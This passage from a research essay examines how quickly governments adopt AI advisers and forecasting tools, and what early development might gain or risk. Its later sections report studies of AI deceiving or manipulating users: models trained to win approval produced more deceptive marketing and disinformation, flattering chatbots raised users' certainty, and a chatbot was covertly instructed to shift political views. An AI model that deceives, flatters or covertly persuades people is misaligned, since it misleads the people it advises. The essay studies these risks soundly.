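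Forecasting fits the claim less well. AI can already forecast better than most of the people it would advise, yet many of Ming's participants failed to use that advantage. More development could help if it improved how the tool presents its advice and when it challenges the user. If developers instead funded features that users rate highly, they might produce a popular tool that confirmed people's mistakes. They would need trials that measure people's decisions to notice the difference. Forethought's view that useful tools are already possible is a judgement about what developers could build, not a result from such trials.

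## How long do decision-makers take to adopt a tool that works?

Even if a trial showed that officials make better decisions with an AI adviser, the adviser wouldn't affect their decisions until they had heard about it, got permission to use it, learned how it works and come to rely on it. American intelligence agencies had their own forecasting market for ten years, and analysts cited it in at most about two reports a year.

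### Six sources of delay

Officials first have to know that a tool exists and works. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2024 may badly underestimate current models until something prompts them to try a newer one.

Then the agency has to buy the tool. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists what slows this down in the US federal government, including convoluted purchasing rules, tight budgets, too few technical staff and old computer systems that don't work with one another. Staff also gain little by trying something new, and risk blame if it fails.

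Security approval can delay even a famous product. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's AI portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). If the leading models' time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they grew by about 40% during the eight-week delay.

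Training takes longer if the tool changes how an office works. An official can learn to question a forecasting model in an afternoon, but a department that wants forecasts in every policy paper has to agree who runs the model, who checks its answers, and what happens when a minister disagrees with them.

Trust in a tool depends partly on its record of correct answers and partly on who else relies on it. The deferral argument assumes that officials will listen even when the tool's advice contradicts them, which is when the advice is most useful but also when they least want to hear it.

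| Stage | What more capable AI could speed up | What would still take people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Preparing a demonstration on the official's own problem | Deciding to look |
| Procurement | Drafting contracts, comparing bids, checking legal requirements | Budget cycles and several layers of approval |
| Security approval | Testing software and fixing flaws | Vetting staff and deciding who accepts the risk |
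| Training | Tutoring each user | Changing routines and responsibilities |
| Trust | Testing the tool on past events | Waiting for live results, and watching colleagues use it |
| Unwelcome advice | Explaining the reasons and answering objections | Admitting a mistake or contradicting a superior |

More capable AI could make some stages of adoption longer. Vaintrob expects AI agents, which act on their own, to be especially hard to deploy in government. An agency should also test them more carefully than a chatbot that only answers questions. But a forecasting tool that runs on a platform the agency has already approved could skip most of the procurement and some of the security work.

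### How far adoption has got

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune. In a Gallup survey published in November, 16% of US employees said they used it at work every day. These figures cover every kind of use, from editing emails to planning a merger, so the share who rely on it for important decisions is probably much smaller.

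In April 2025 Vaintrob found that the federal government was behind private employers in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen because a company that fails to adapt loses customers, while an agency that fails to adapt usually survives. Vaintrob also reasoned that early users gain money and experience that help them adopt the next system.

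Vaintrob also argues that a fixed delay matters more as AI speeds up. Suppose an agency always uses models that are a year old, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. The agency's models will have about a tenth of the leading time horizon, or less if progress accelerates further. If companies have models with a 27-hour time horizon today, the agency's have 2.7 hours. A year later the figures are about 270 and 27, so the gap in hours has grown. Vaintrob thinks the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority, or if the government began to control AI development more directly.

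Adoption did become more of a priority. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) concluded from agencies' inventories, job data and interviews that adoption had accelerated, though a few large agencies still accounted for most of it. The Pentagon launched its AI portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and by July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the 3 million military and civilian workers who were getting access to ChatGPT and Grok through the portal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

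About half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is a sixth of the workforce, close to the 16% of all employees who use AI daily according to Gallup, though the Pentagon may not define a "power user" as a daily user. A large employer can evidently get most of its staff to open an AI tool within a year, but getting them to build their work around it seems to take longer.

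Some officials doing sensitive work have also gained the access that MacAskill and Moorhouse found lacking in 2025. By September 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models for classified work and was about to replace them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of leading models tuned for military use. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

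The old barrier has therefore weakened, at least in American defence and intelligence. But an agency can also lose access to a leading model. Analysts who had learned when to trust Claude would have to learn when to trust its replacement, so part of the adoption lag can start over whenever a government changes supplier.

### Do the dangers spread slowly too?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because there is a limit to how fast people and organisations can change. They distinguish between inventing a better model, building products with it, and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, and the whole process took about forty years.

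Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. For example, an AI tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. An official who hesitates to trust an AI adviser on the strength of a benchmark may be sensible.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, good advice will spread slowly, but so will many of the problems that officials need advice about. If companies take twenty years to automate their offices, governments will have twenty years to deal with the job losses. A labour ministry that needs five years to adopt a good forecasting tool would still have it in time for most of the decisions.

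Slow adoption protects less well against dangers that need only a few adopters. An intelligence explosion could begin once one AI company used AI to do its research, even if hospitals, banks and ministries had hardly changed. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters. Anthropic was already using Claude heavily in its research in a year when about three-quarters of American businesses used no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even a very capable AI has little power until people give it some, so slow adoption would still protect the rest of society, unless the AI gained power by hacking or persuasion.

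Coding agents show that adoption can take only months. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue about nine months after its release, equivalent to roughly two million people paying $100 a month. Programmers get quick feedback, and they can often install an agent themselves and undo its changes if the code doesn't run. They also benefit directly, because they finish their work sooner.

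A treaty adviser has none of these advantages. For example, officials need permission to use it, and they can't undo a treaty and try again. Coding agents speed up AI research, and treaty advisers could help governments respond to it. If both became good enough on the same day, AI companies would probably be using coding agents long before foreign ministries relied on treaty advisers.

### The intelligence agencies' forecasting market

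American intelligence agencies got a chance to adopt a new forecasting method in 2010, when they opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on their classified network. Participants traded shares in future events, using points instead of money. If a share pays one point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon and nothing otherwise, a price of 0.6 implies about a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

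The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting competition called ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation) from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers collected probabilities from the public and looked for the best way to combine them. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, put them into groups and gave extra weight to the most accurate, who were the first to be called superforecasters.

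*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 41 well-regarded intelligence reports. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied for 99 events. These estimates were off by an average of 42 percentage points, and the market's prices by 30. Traders had seen more recent news than was available when the reports were written, but the reports' average error was still 39 points when the five readers took later events into account.

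The market was more accurate than the reports but still far from reliable. Of the 15 events it gave about a 70% chance, only four happened. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) also found that the five readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.188. The readers' estimates of what the reports implied were closely related to their own opinions. The reports may therefore have scored badly partly because vague sentences are hard to turn into numbers.

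*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) disputes the claim, common among forecasting enthusiasts, that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secrets by 30%. That figure compares the analysts' classified market with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which used thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. When the public forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the advantage therefore came from how the project combined its forecasts, a method the agencies could have copied.

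The intelligence agencies did not adopt the prediction market or ACE's type of poll. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market in its lifetime. No interviewee knew of any attempt to use the polls in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training course. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of the market for a while and then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

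### Why analysts ignored it

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects. Their answers often included more than one obstacle:

- **Bureaucratic politics (60%).** Analysts had no professional reason to cite the market, and some had reasons not to. It gave senior and junior staff equal weight, and it could leave a record of who had been wrong.
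- **Lack of interest (56%).** Decision-makers did not find the numbers useful. One interviewee said that most important choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%.
- **Doubts about accuracy (48%).** Many analysts and officials did not know how well the forecasts had done. One former analyst had assumed that the participants were bored colleagues without "an actual job".
- **Difficulty of use (8%) and lack of transparency (8%).**

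These are opinions, mostly from people with some connection to forecasting, who may find it easier to blame the bureaucracy than the product. But the market was already running on the classified network, so analysts did not have to wait for procurement or security approval. Their delay came from trust, incentives and the demand for advice, the parts of the adoption lag that better technology shortens least.

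The agencies also kept starting again. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 American government forecasting programmes since 1994. Eleven had closed by the time it was written, and the classified market had lost its funding. Many were research projects that probably had planned end dates, so closure doesn't mean the research failed. Ciocca and colleagues argue that some advanced the science without a clear user in mind, and that others fell into the "valley of death", where researchers stop paying for a technology before an operational agency considers it mature enough to buy.

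Their interviewees gave an average probability of 74% that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. A new platform, INFER, opened to the public in February 2022. RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, relaunched it in September 2024, hoping to lead the world in crowd forecasting on US policy (RAND 2024). RAND has since shut it down, after more than 200,000 forecasts. The ten years are not over, so the government could still adopt such a platform in that time.

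### What could be different with AI

The history of the prediction market suggests that accuracy alone won't persuade officials to use AI forecasters. Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important step was to find a powerful "champion", such as a senior official who asked to see the forecast in every briefing. Analysts would then have a reason to provide it.

A champion outside government may not be enough to get a tool adopted. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, who had presented the ACE programme at its launch in 2010. Matheny said that forecasting strategies just one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, but RAND's own platform still closed.

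Agencies could also require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent of the interviewees favoured this, but others expected analysts to resist the rule or treat it as a formality. The rule could quickly increase the number of citations without changing any decisions.

AI forecasting avoids some of the market's weaknesses. A market price comes without reasons, and several officials said they wanted to know the reasons for a forecast. An AI forecaster can give reasons, though they may not be the real causes of its answer. It can also answer an official's question the same morning it comes up, whereas a market needs time and enough traders. Millions of staff already have access to an approved assistant, so an agency could add a forecasting tool without asking them to learn a separate system.

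AI would do less to reduce fear of embarrassment, and might make it worse. A public record showing that a machine forecasts better than a senior analyst threatens the analyst's status more directly than a prediction market the analyst can join. Officials could avoid this by consulting an AI privately before a meeting. That might greatly shorten the adoption lag, but it would also make it hard to know whether they were using the tool well.

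Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to influence. Ciocca and colleagues describe Cosmic Bazaar, a British government forecasting platform, as a possible model for success. In about its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. But the American market attracted over three times as many people over its lifetime, and analysts still hardly cited it. The Pentagon's 2 million weekly users show that staff have access to AI and find some use for it. To find out whether it affects decisions, someone would have to check how often a forecast changed a recommendation and whether the new recommendation was better.

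A crisis could shorten all of these delays. One interviewee said that agencies usually accept new sources of analysis only after a disaster like the September 11 attacks. Vaintrob worries that an agency that has put off adopting AI may then rush to install powerful systems with little testing, few staff who understand them and a weak bargaining position with the companies that sell them. Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice, along with tools that agencies could deploy quickly. The experts would still need clearances and the tools would need agency approval, so much of that work would have to happen before the crisis.

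## How much would an early start gain?

Preparing before a crisis saves time only if nobody else would have done the work soon anyway and the work is still useful when better AI arrives. In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that work on some AI tools meets both conditions. They argued that it could bring fashionable products forward by weeks or months, and neglected ones even by years.

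### What a few months could change

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that money and talent are still flowing into AI, which suggests that the industry has more good opportunities than people to take them. Extra effort on a neglected tool should therefore speed up its development, at least for a while. This is a general argument about growing industries that they did not test on past tools, so their estimates of months and years are rough guesses.

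When AI improves quickly, even a few months' delay leaves people with much weaker tools. But a small shift matters most when it brings a remedy into use before the danger instead of after it. Suppose AI will be able to run a convincing disinformation campaign in June, and a fact-checker that can keep up will be in use by August. Bringing the fact-checker forward by three months would put it in use in May, before the first campaign. If it would otherwise have come two years after the danger, bringing it forward by three months would still leave the public unprotected for 21 months. The lead can be temporary, because even if a rival product appears in September, the public will have been protected over the summer. But nobody can be sure in advance which dangers and remedies will arrive so close together.

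Speeding up a remedy also needs less agreement than delaying a danger. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) notes that one team can build something on its own, whereas if one developer gives up a profitable technology, another may develop it instead.

### Five levers

One way to develop a tool sooner is to start collecting the data developers will need to train it. To build an adviser that catches serious mistakes, for example, someone could compile a large set of past decisions with the errors identified. To automate a kind of research, a team could save its working notes and record its discussions. Most organisations keep their old drafts, so gathering those later may take little work, but unrecorded conversations are lost. Forethought returned to this idea in 2026 and singled out such collections as good early projects, because people have to produce the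 data at human speed and more AI labour may not make them faster.

Scoring performance automatically could help too, because it lets a program practise by itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo improved at the board game Go this way, by playing against itself. For negotiation tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest a benchmark that might give two AI delegates secret preferences and measure how close their agreement comes to the best one available. Developers would also compete for the top score, so a prize for a good benchmark could achieve more than the same money spent on collecting data.

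Scaffolding is software built around a model, like the programs that improved AI forecasts by about as much as nine months of progress in the models. That is the best measured example of a tool arriving months earlier. The next generation of models may make some scaffolding useless, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data that speeds up later work.

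The fourth lever is the allocation of computing power. Once AI does most research, how fast each tool improves will depend on how much of that power it gets. An AI company's leaders could promise a share in advance to treaty monitoring, for example, so that the work starts on the first day of the window. Such a promise could have a very large effect, but only if a few executives or officials keep it when the computers are most valuable for something else.

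Finally, people can remove barriers to using these tools that have little to do with AI. A government might refuse to tell an AI mediator its real demands until it trusts the system that protects its secrets, so engineers could develop that system before the mediator works well. Others could simplify a tool's interface, build the reputation of the organisation behind it, or help an agency prepare to adopt it.

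The best way to advance a tool depends on what is holding it back. Analysts had no professional reason to cite the American intelligence agencies' prediction market, so more training data would not have helped it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Businesses may already have taken the best opportunities. Companies would pay for reliable forecasts and faster negotiations, so somebody will presumably sell them. Charitable funding can even displace commercial work. If a foundation pays for a forecasting tool, a company that was about to build one may work on something else, leaving the tool no further along than it would have been without the foundation's money.

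Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that this happens but reply that markets can take a year or two to adjust, which could be longer than the whole window. They also advise choosing tools with few paying customers. By that standard, short-range forecasting is now a poor choice, because several companies already compete at it and AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Treaty monitoring is a better choice, because its only customers may be a few governments, which might not buy it until they have a treaty to monitor.

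Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. The foundation expected AI companies to reduce obvious errors in their products, such as invented court cases, because customers notice them. It thought subtler errors and biases might survive because they don't hurt sales. It therefore wanted to pay for tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether people are better informed after talking to it.

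Another objection is that automation will make early work easy to repeat. If AI could build a fact-checker cheaply in a month, a team that built one by hand today would save a later team only that month and a little money. Early teams could instead work on whatever AI will speed up least, such as tasks that need human participants. But this reply accepts much of the objection, because the case for writing polished software early then rests mostly on its use before research is automated.

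Early work may also become obsolete, as older machine-translation systems did when deep learning replaced them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or building things that many kinds of model can use, such as high-quality datasets. Near-term gains help with decisions made during the window only if the window is near, so datasets are the safer choice if it might be ten years away.

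Despite these objections, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk focus on speeding up useful applications. They gave no calculation for that figure, and their replies to the objections support a narrower programme than "build the tools now".

### Finnveden's tests for work that lasts

Lukas Finnveden proposed two tests in the August 2024 essay for Forethought. The first is whether the work will still help when developers have far more computing power. General methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". A forecasting program that follows a fixed series of steps written by experts would probably fail, because Finnveden expected later systems to move freely between different kinds of reasoning. Software that writes and resolves thousands of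 forecasting questions would pass, because more computing power produces more questions to learn from.

The other test is whether richer companies will do the same work better for their own reasons. Finnveden therefore advised against general projects such as making AI agents work for longer or learning to train models on text written by other models. He also thought it unambitious to build tools for a single well-defined analysis, such as finding and combining medical trials, because automating it perfectly would hardly speed up strategic work.

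One project that does well on both is training a model on text in date order and saving copies along the way. The copies would give developers the models they need to test long-range forecasting on past events. A company has to choose this method before a large training run begins, and it won't risk an expensive run unless smaller trials have shown that the method doesn't make the model worse. If those trials start late, their results could come too late for the run that matters.

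Experiments with people are even harder to postpone. Researchers can hide the last decade from a model, but not from a person who lived through it. A study of whether an AI adviser helps officials predict events a year ahead will therefore take at least a year, however good the AI is.

The record since 2024 gives some support for building tests early. ForecastBench, introduced that year, uses software to write its questions, and it was still scoring new systems in 2026, long after people had stopped using the models it first tested. xAI and Google DeepMind both entered systems, so the benchmark did give companies a target. Nobody has shown that AI forecasting would have improved more slowly without it.

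Finnveden saw some value in work that fails the tests. A demonstration might alert a government to what is coming even if the software behind it is useless a year later, and its builders would know how to build the next one. But he was unsure whether any demonstration would persuade officials more than their general impression of how clever the latest chatbot is. He also weakly favoured improving forecasting tools outside government before offering them to officials. That would avoid friction and a bad first impression, but it would postpone the slowest part of adoption.

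### What funders have paid for since 2025

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* was a 12-week programme that began in July 2025. The foundation, which helps start new organisations, offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 each and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to plan and prototype tools for reasoning and coordination, then present them to possible funders. According to a later reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects were continuing, several with the foundation's support, and the foundation had not decided whether to run more fellowships. Its continued funding shows that it still considers those projects promising, but does not show that any official uses them.

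In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation set aside about $200,000 for a competition called *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*. Entrants had until 19 July to submit AI methods for investigating difficult questions. The test cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The foundation wanted to know whether a method would improve with better AI or more computing power, much as Finnveden had advised, and whether other teams could build on the results. It also planned to use good entries in its own decisions, which would give the winners at least one early user.

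The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announced a second group of grants made with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation. The first group had already produced early prototypes, including a writing tool meant to keep the user's own voice, but these are far from being able to advise a foreign ministry.

Coefficient Giving planned to spend far more, about $8 million to $10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Less than three weeks after the February 2026 deadline, it announced that it would close its Forecasting Fund and support fewer projects than planned. The fund ended on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes. An early start depends on continued funding until the tool is needed, and this dependence was also a weakness of the American government's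 forecasting programmes.

### Did the money move a tool forward?

The clearest sign that an early start helped comes from Community Notes on X, which admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the software that wrote the first AI note to win the approval of human raters. One model searched the web, and another drafted a note, checked that the linked page supported it, and filtered out weak notes and replies to jokes. Readers saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. The developer credits funding from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation, and doubts the team would have done the work without it.

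The funding probably gained weeks, or at most a couple of months. X had already built the interface and opened it to outside developers. By early November, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Li and Bakker started running their own academic note writer that month. Without the funded team, one of the others would presumably have produced the first approved note soon afterwards.

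Larger efforts then overtook the early ones. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own writer alone produced 52%. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts had begun the admission process, 32 had published a note for rating, and 19 were still active. This looks very much like the swamping that critics of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would predict, and the gain was about what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected for a fashionable product.

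But Community Notes also shows how much time early work on adoption can save. X started the system in January 2021 with human writers, and spent more than four years recruiting raters and refining its rule for choosing notes. When AI writers arrived, readers already knew what a note was, and the same raters could judge the AI-written ones. In about nine months, AI went from writing none of the visible notes to writing half of them. X could keep almost all of the rating system, even though the first AI writer's software was soon out of date.

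X didn't build the system to prepare for AI, and readers see the notes under posts without having to adopt anything. A ministry would find a similar change much harder. Still, the example suggests that an agency could gain more by setting up a trusted way to check and use forecasts than by building its own forecaster.

### A worked example

The value of an early start depends on how much of the work carries over and how long the window lasts. In an example with invented numbers, developers need one month to build an excellent version of a mediation tool once AI automates research, and foreign ministries need 12 months to adopt it. The window is equally likely to last 3, 12 or 60 months, and the tool is in time if ministries rely on it before the window closes.

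The ministries could begin adoption before the window opens, using a weaker version of the tool. They would arrange security approval, train staff and settle small disputes with it. Let *B* be the months of building, *A* the months of adoption, *E* the months of early adoption work, and *c* the fraction of that work that still counts when the better version arrives. The tool then comes into use

*B + A − c·E* months

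after the window opens, as long as *c·E* is no larger than *A*.

| Plan | Months until the tool is in use | Windows in which it is in time | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything when the window opens | 13 | 60 months | 1 in 3 |
| The same, but build the tool in a day | just over 12 | 60 months | 1 in 3 |
| Start adoption 12 months earlier, half carries over | 7 | 12 and 60 months | 2 in 3 |
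| Start adoption 12 months earlier, all carries over | 1 | 3, 12 and 60 months | 3 in 3 |
| The same, but building takes six months | 6 | 12 and 60 months | 2 in 3 |

Building the tool in a day instead of a month barely helps, because the ministries still need a year to adopt it. Building speed matters only after they have done most of the adoption work. Then the tool arrives in time for the shortest window if it takes one month to build, but not if it takes six.

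The gain also comes in jumps. With slightly more than one month of useful early work, the tool arrives in time for the 12-month window. Further work adds nothing until the total passes ten months, when the tool also arrives in time for the three-month window. Real windows could be any length, so the benefit would rise more smoothly. But if most of the probability lay near 12 months, Cotra's default guess, a modest head start could still help a great deal.

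An early start gains less if a company would have started early without charitable help. Suppose a company would have begun adoption work six months before the window, and all of that work carried over. The tool would then have been in use after seven months anyway, in time for two of the three windows. Starting 12 months early would add only the remaining one, instead of the two it would add if nobody else had started before the window.

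Almost nothing is known about the real value of *c*. Tewari's model of AI adoption assumes that skills from a pilot carry over, and Community Notes is one favourable case. Changing suppliers could make much of what staff had learned about a particular model useless, though the agency would keep its rules for checking advice. A failed trial could even make *c* negative if officials remembered the bad advice and refused to try the better version.

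### If the milestone comes late

Suppose a team starts adoption work in December 2026 because it expects the window to open a year later, but the window opens in December 2031. If the team stopped after the first year, staff would leave and procedures would lapse. If half the remaining benefit disappeared each year, 12 months of progress would shrink to about three weeks by 2031. The tool would come into use a little over 12 months after the window opened, so the team would have the same one-in-three chance as if it had done nothing.

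If the team instead kept the ministries using the tool, it could be in time for all three windows. But it would have paid for five years of work. Assuming equal spending each year and full carry-over, a team that began in December 2030 could have had the same result for a fifth of the cost. The longer delay also gives companies time to build and sell similar tools, so less of the result would be due to the early team.

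Nobody will know in advance that December 2030 is the right time to begin, so it makes sense to choose early work that is cheap to maintain or useful in the meantime. A dataset of past mistakes costs little to store for five years. A forecasting service loses staff and users if it stands idle, but a ministry that consults it every week about grain prices and elections has a reason to keep paying for it, whenever the right time turns out to be.

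## Could tools that arrive early do harm?

Tools that arrive early could do harm in several ways. For example, a ministry that has consulted the same forecasting service every week for five years may keep using it after a better one appears.

### Trust lock-in

Forethought ranks trust lock-in among the two biggest risks of rapid progress in epistemic tools. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so a tool with an early lead can keep it. Someone with an agenda could build a supposedly neutral fact-checker to manipulate its users. Forethought thinks it perhaps more likely that a mediocre tool will win users' trust first, and that its owner will then have a commercial reason to make it promote itself and disparage its rivals.

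Chatbots may already benefit from being first. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 71.9% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, and they rated their satisfaction 1.34 points higher than people who had switched from another assistant. Starting with ChatGPT may not have caused the difference, since people who started with it and disliked it have probably left. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes an obstacle to switching: users who move to a rival lose the memory an assistant has built up about them, unless they have a right to take it with them.

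Moving to a new assistant may be easier than this suggests. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (published November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited people to a new chatbot and asked those who already used AI to have their old assistant write a handover document for it. Within a month, average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, though the researchers were paying people to use it.

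Forethought worries most about lock-in for tools that track misinformation, because a tool that many people trust to check what is true has enormous influence. On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) counted 1,671,841 requests in English for fact-checks from Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. But most people had not made a habit of it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform and found that 76.8% of users had called on it only once. The sample misses some of these users' other requests, so the true share is probably lower.

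People may also choose a fact-checker for its politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested one chatbot that drew on left-leaning news outlets and another that drew on right-leaning ones. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate. Participants also tended to follow the bots' verdicts, correct or not. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point out of five, roughly as much as it rose after a correct verdict.

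Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first, whenever such tools arrive. If careful developers hold back for fear of lock-in, they may leave that advantage to someone careless. This is a good argument for launching early if a developer has the better tool, but nearly every developer believes it does. The argument also assumes that someone else would soon launch a similar tool. If nobody would, an early launch makes the public rely on such tools, as well as determining which one they rely on.

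### Errors that users like

Forethought warns that if developers can't score advice, and instead reward the answers people like, a tool could become very good at the wrong thing without anyone noticing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gives the example of a white paper, which readers can rate with a thumbs-up. Training on enough of these ratings will produce an AI that writes plans readers find convincing. It is much harder to train an AI on whether a plan works when thousands of people carry it out.

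El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured this kind of drift by training models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

Real conversations show a similar trade-off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most effective method was a prompt that led models to fill their answers with information. Costello and colleagues found that debunking also works mainly through facts and arguments, so users can't protect themselves just by choosing tools that cite a lot of evidence.

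Flattery is another way to win approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those given a flattering model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those given a neutral one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites other studies in which flattering AI made political opinions more extreme and more certain, and made it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task. A flattering adviser could make an official who already favoured a treaty more confident in that view without making them better informed.

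Developers can largely prevent these errors where they know the truth. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement. The best model affirmed it in 0.08% of responses and the worst in 12.3%. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories. But developers can only run such tests with statements already known to be false, and nobody has a list of those for foreign policy.

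Forethought's main remedy is to let outsiders audit how the tools work and settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Small organisations with good incentives could publish the evaluations, which would cost less than building rival tools. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that the AI supply part of the evidence by stating how it weighed conflicting sources and what would change its conclusion. They acknowledge that today's models often produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. If auditors use a second AI to check the first, they have to find out whether the second makes smaller errors or just different ones.

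Audits could guide a ministry's purchases, but they might not protect the people who use a bad tool anyway. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants, some of whom were warned that a chatbot might take their side even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but it did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace.

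### How far could a biased tool move people?

Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could secretly change its users' opinions. After everyone had used the same chatbot for four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the people with the ordinary chatbot then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

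The secret persuader rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned it. If those users didn't change their minds at all, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations, so passing remarks had little effect even on the people who saw them.

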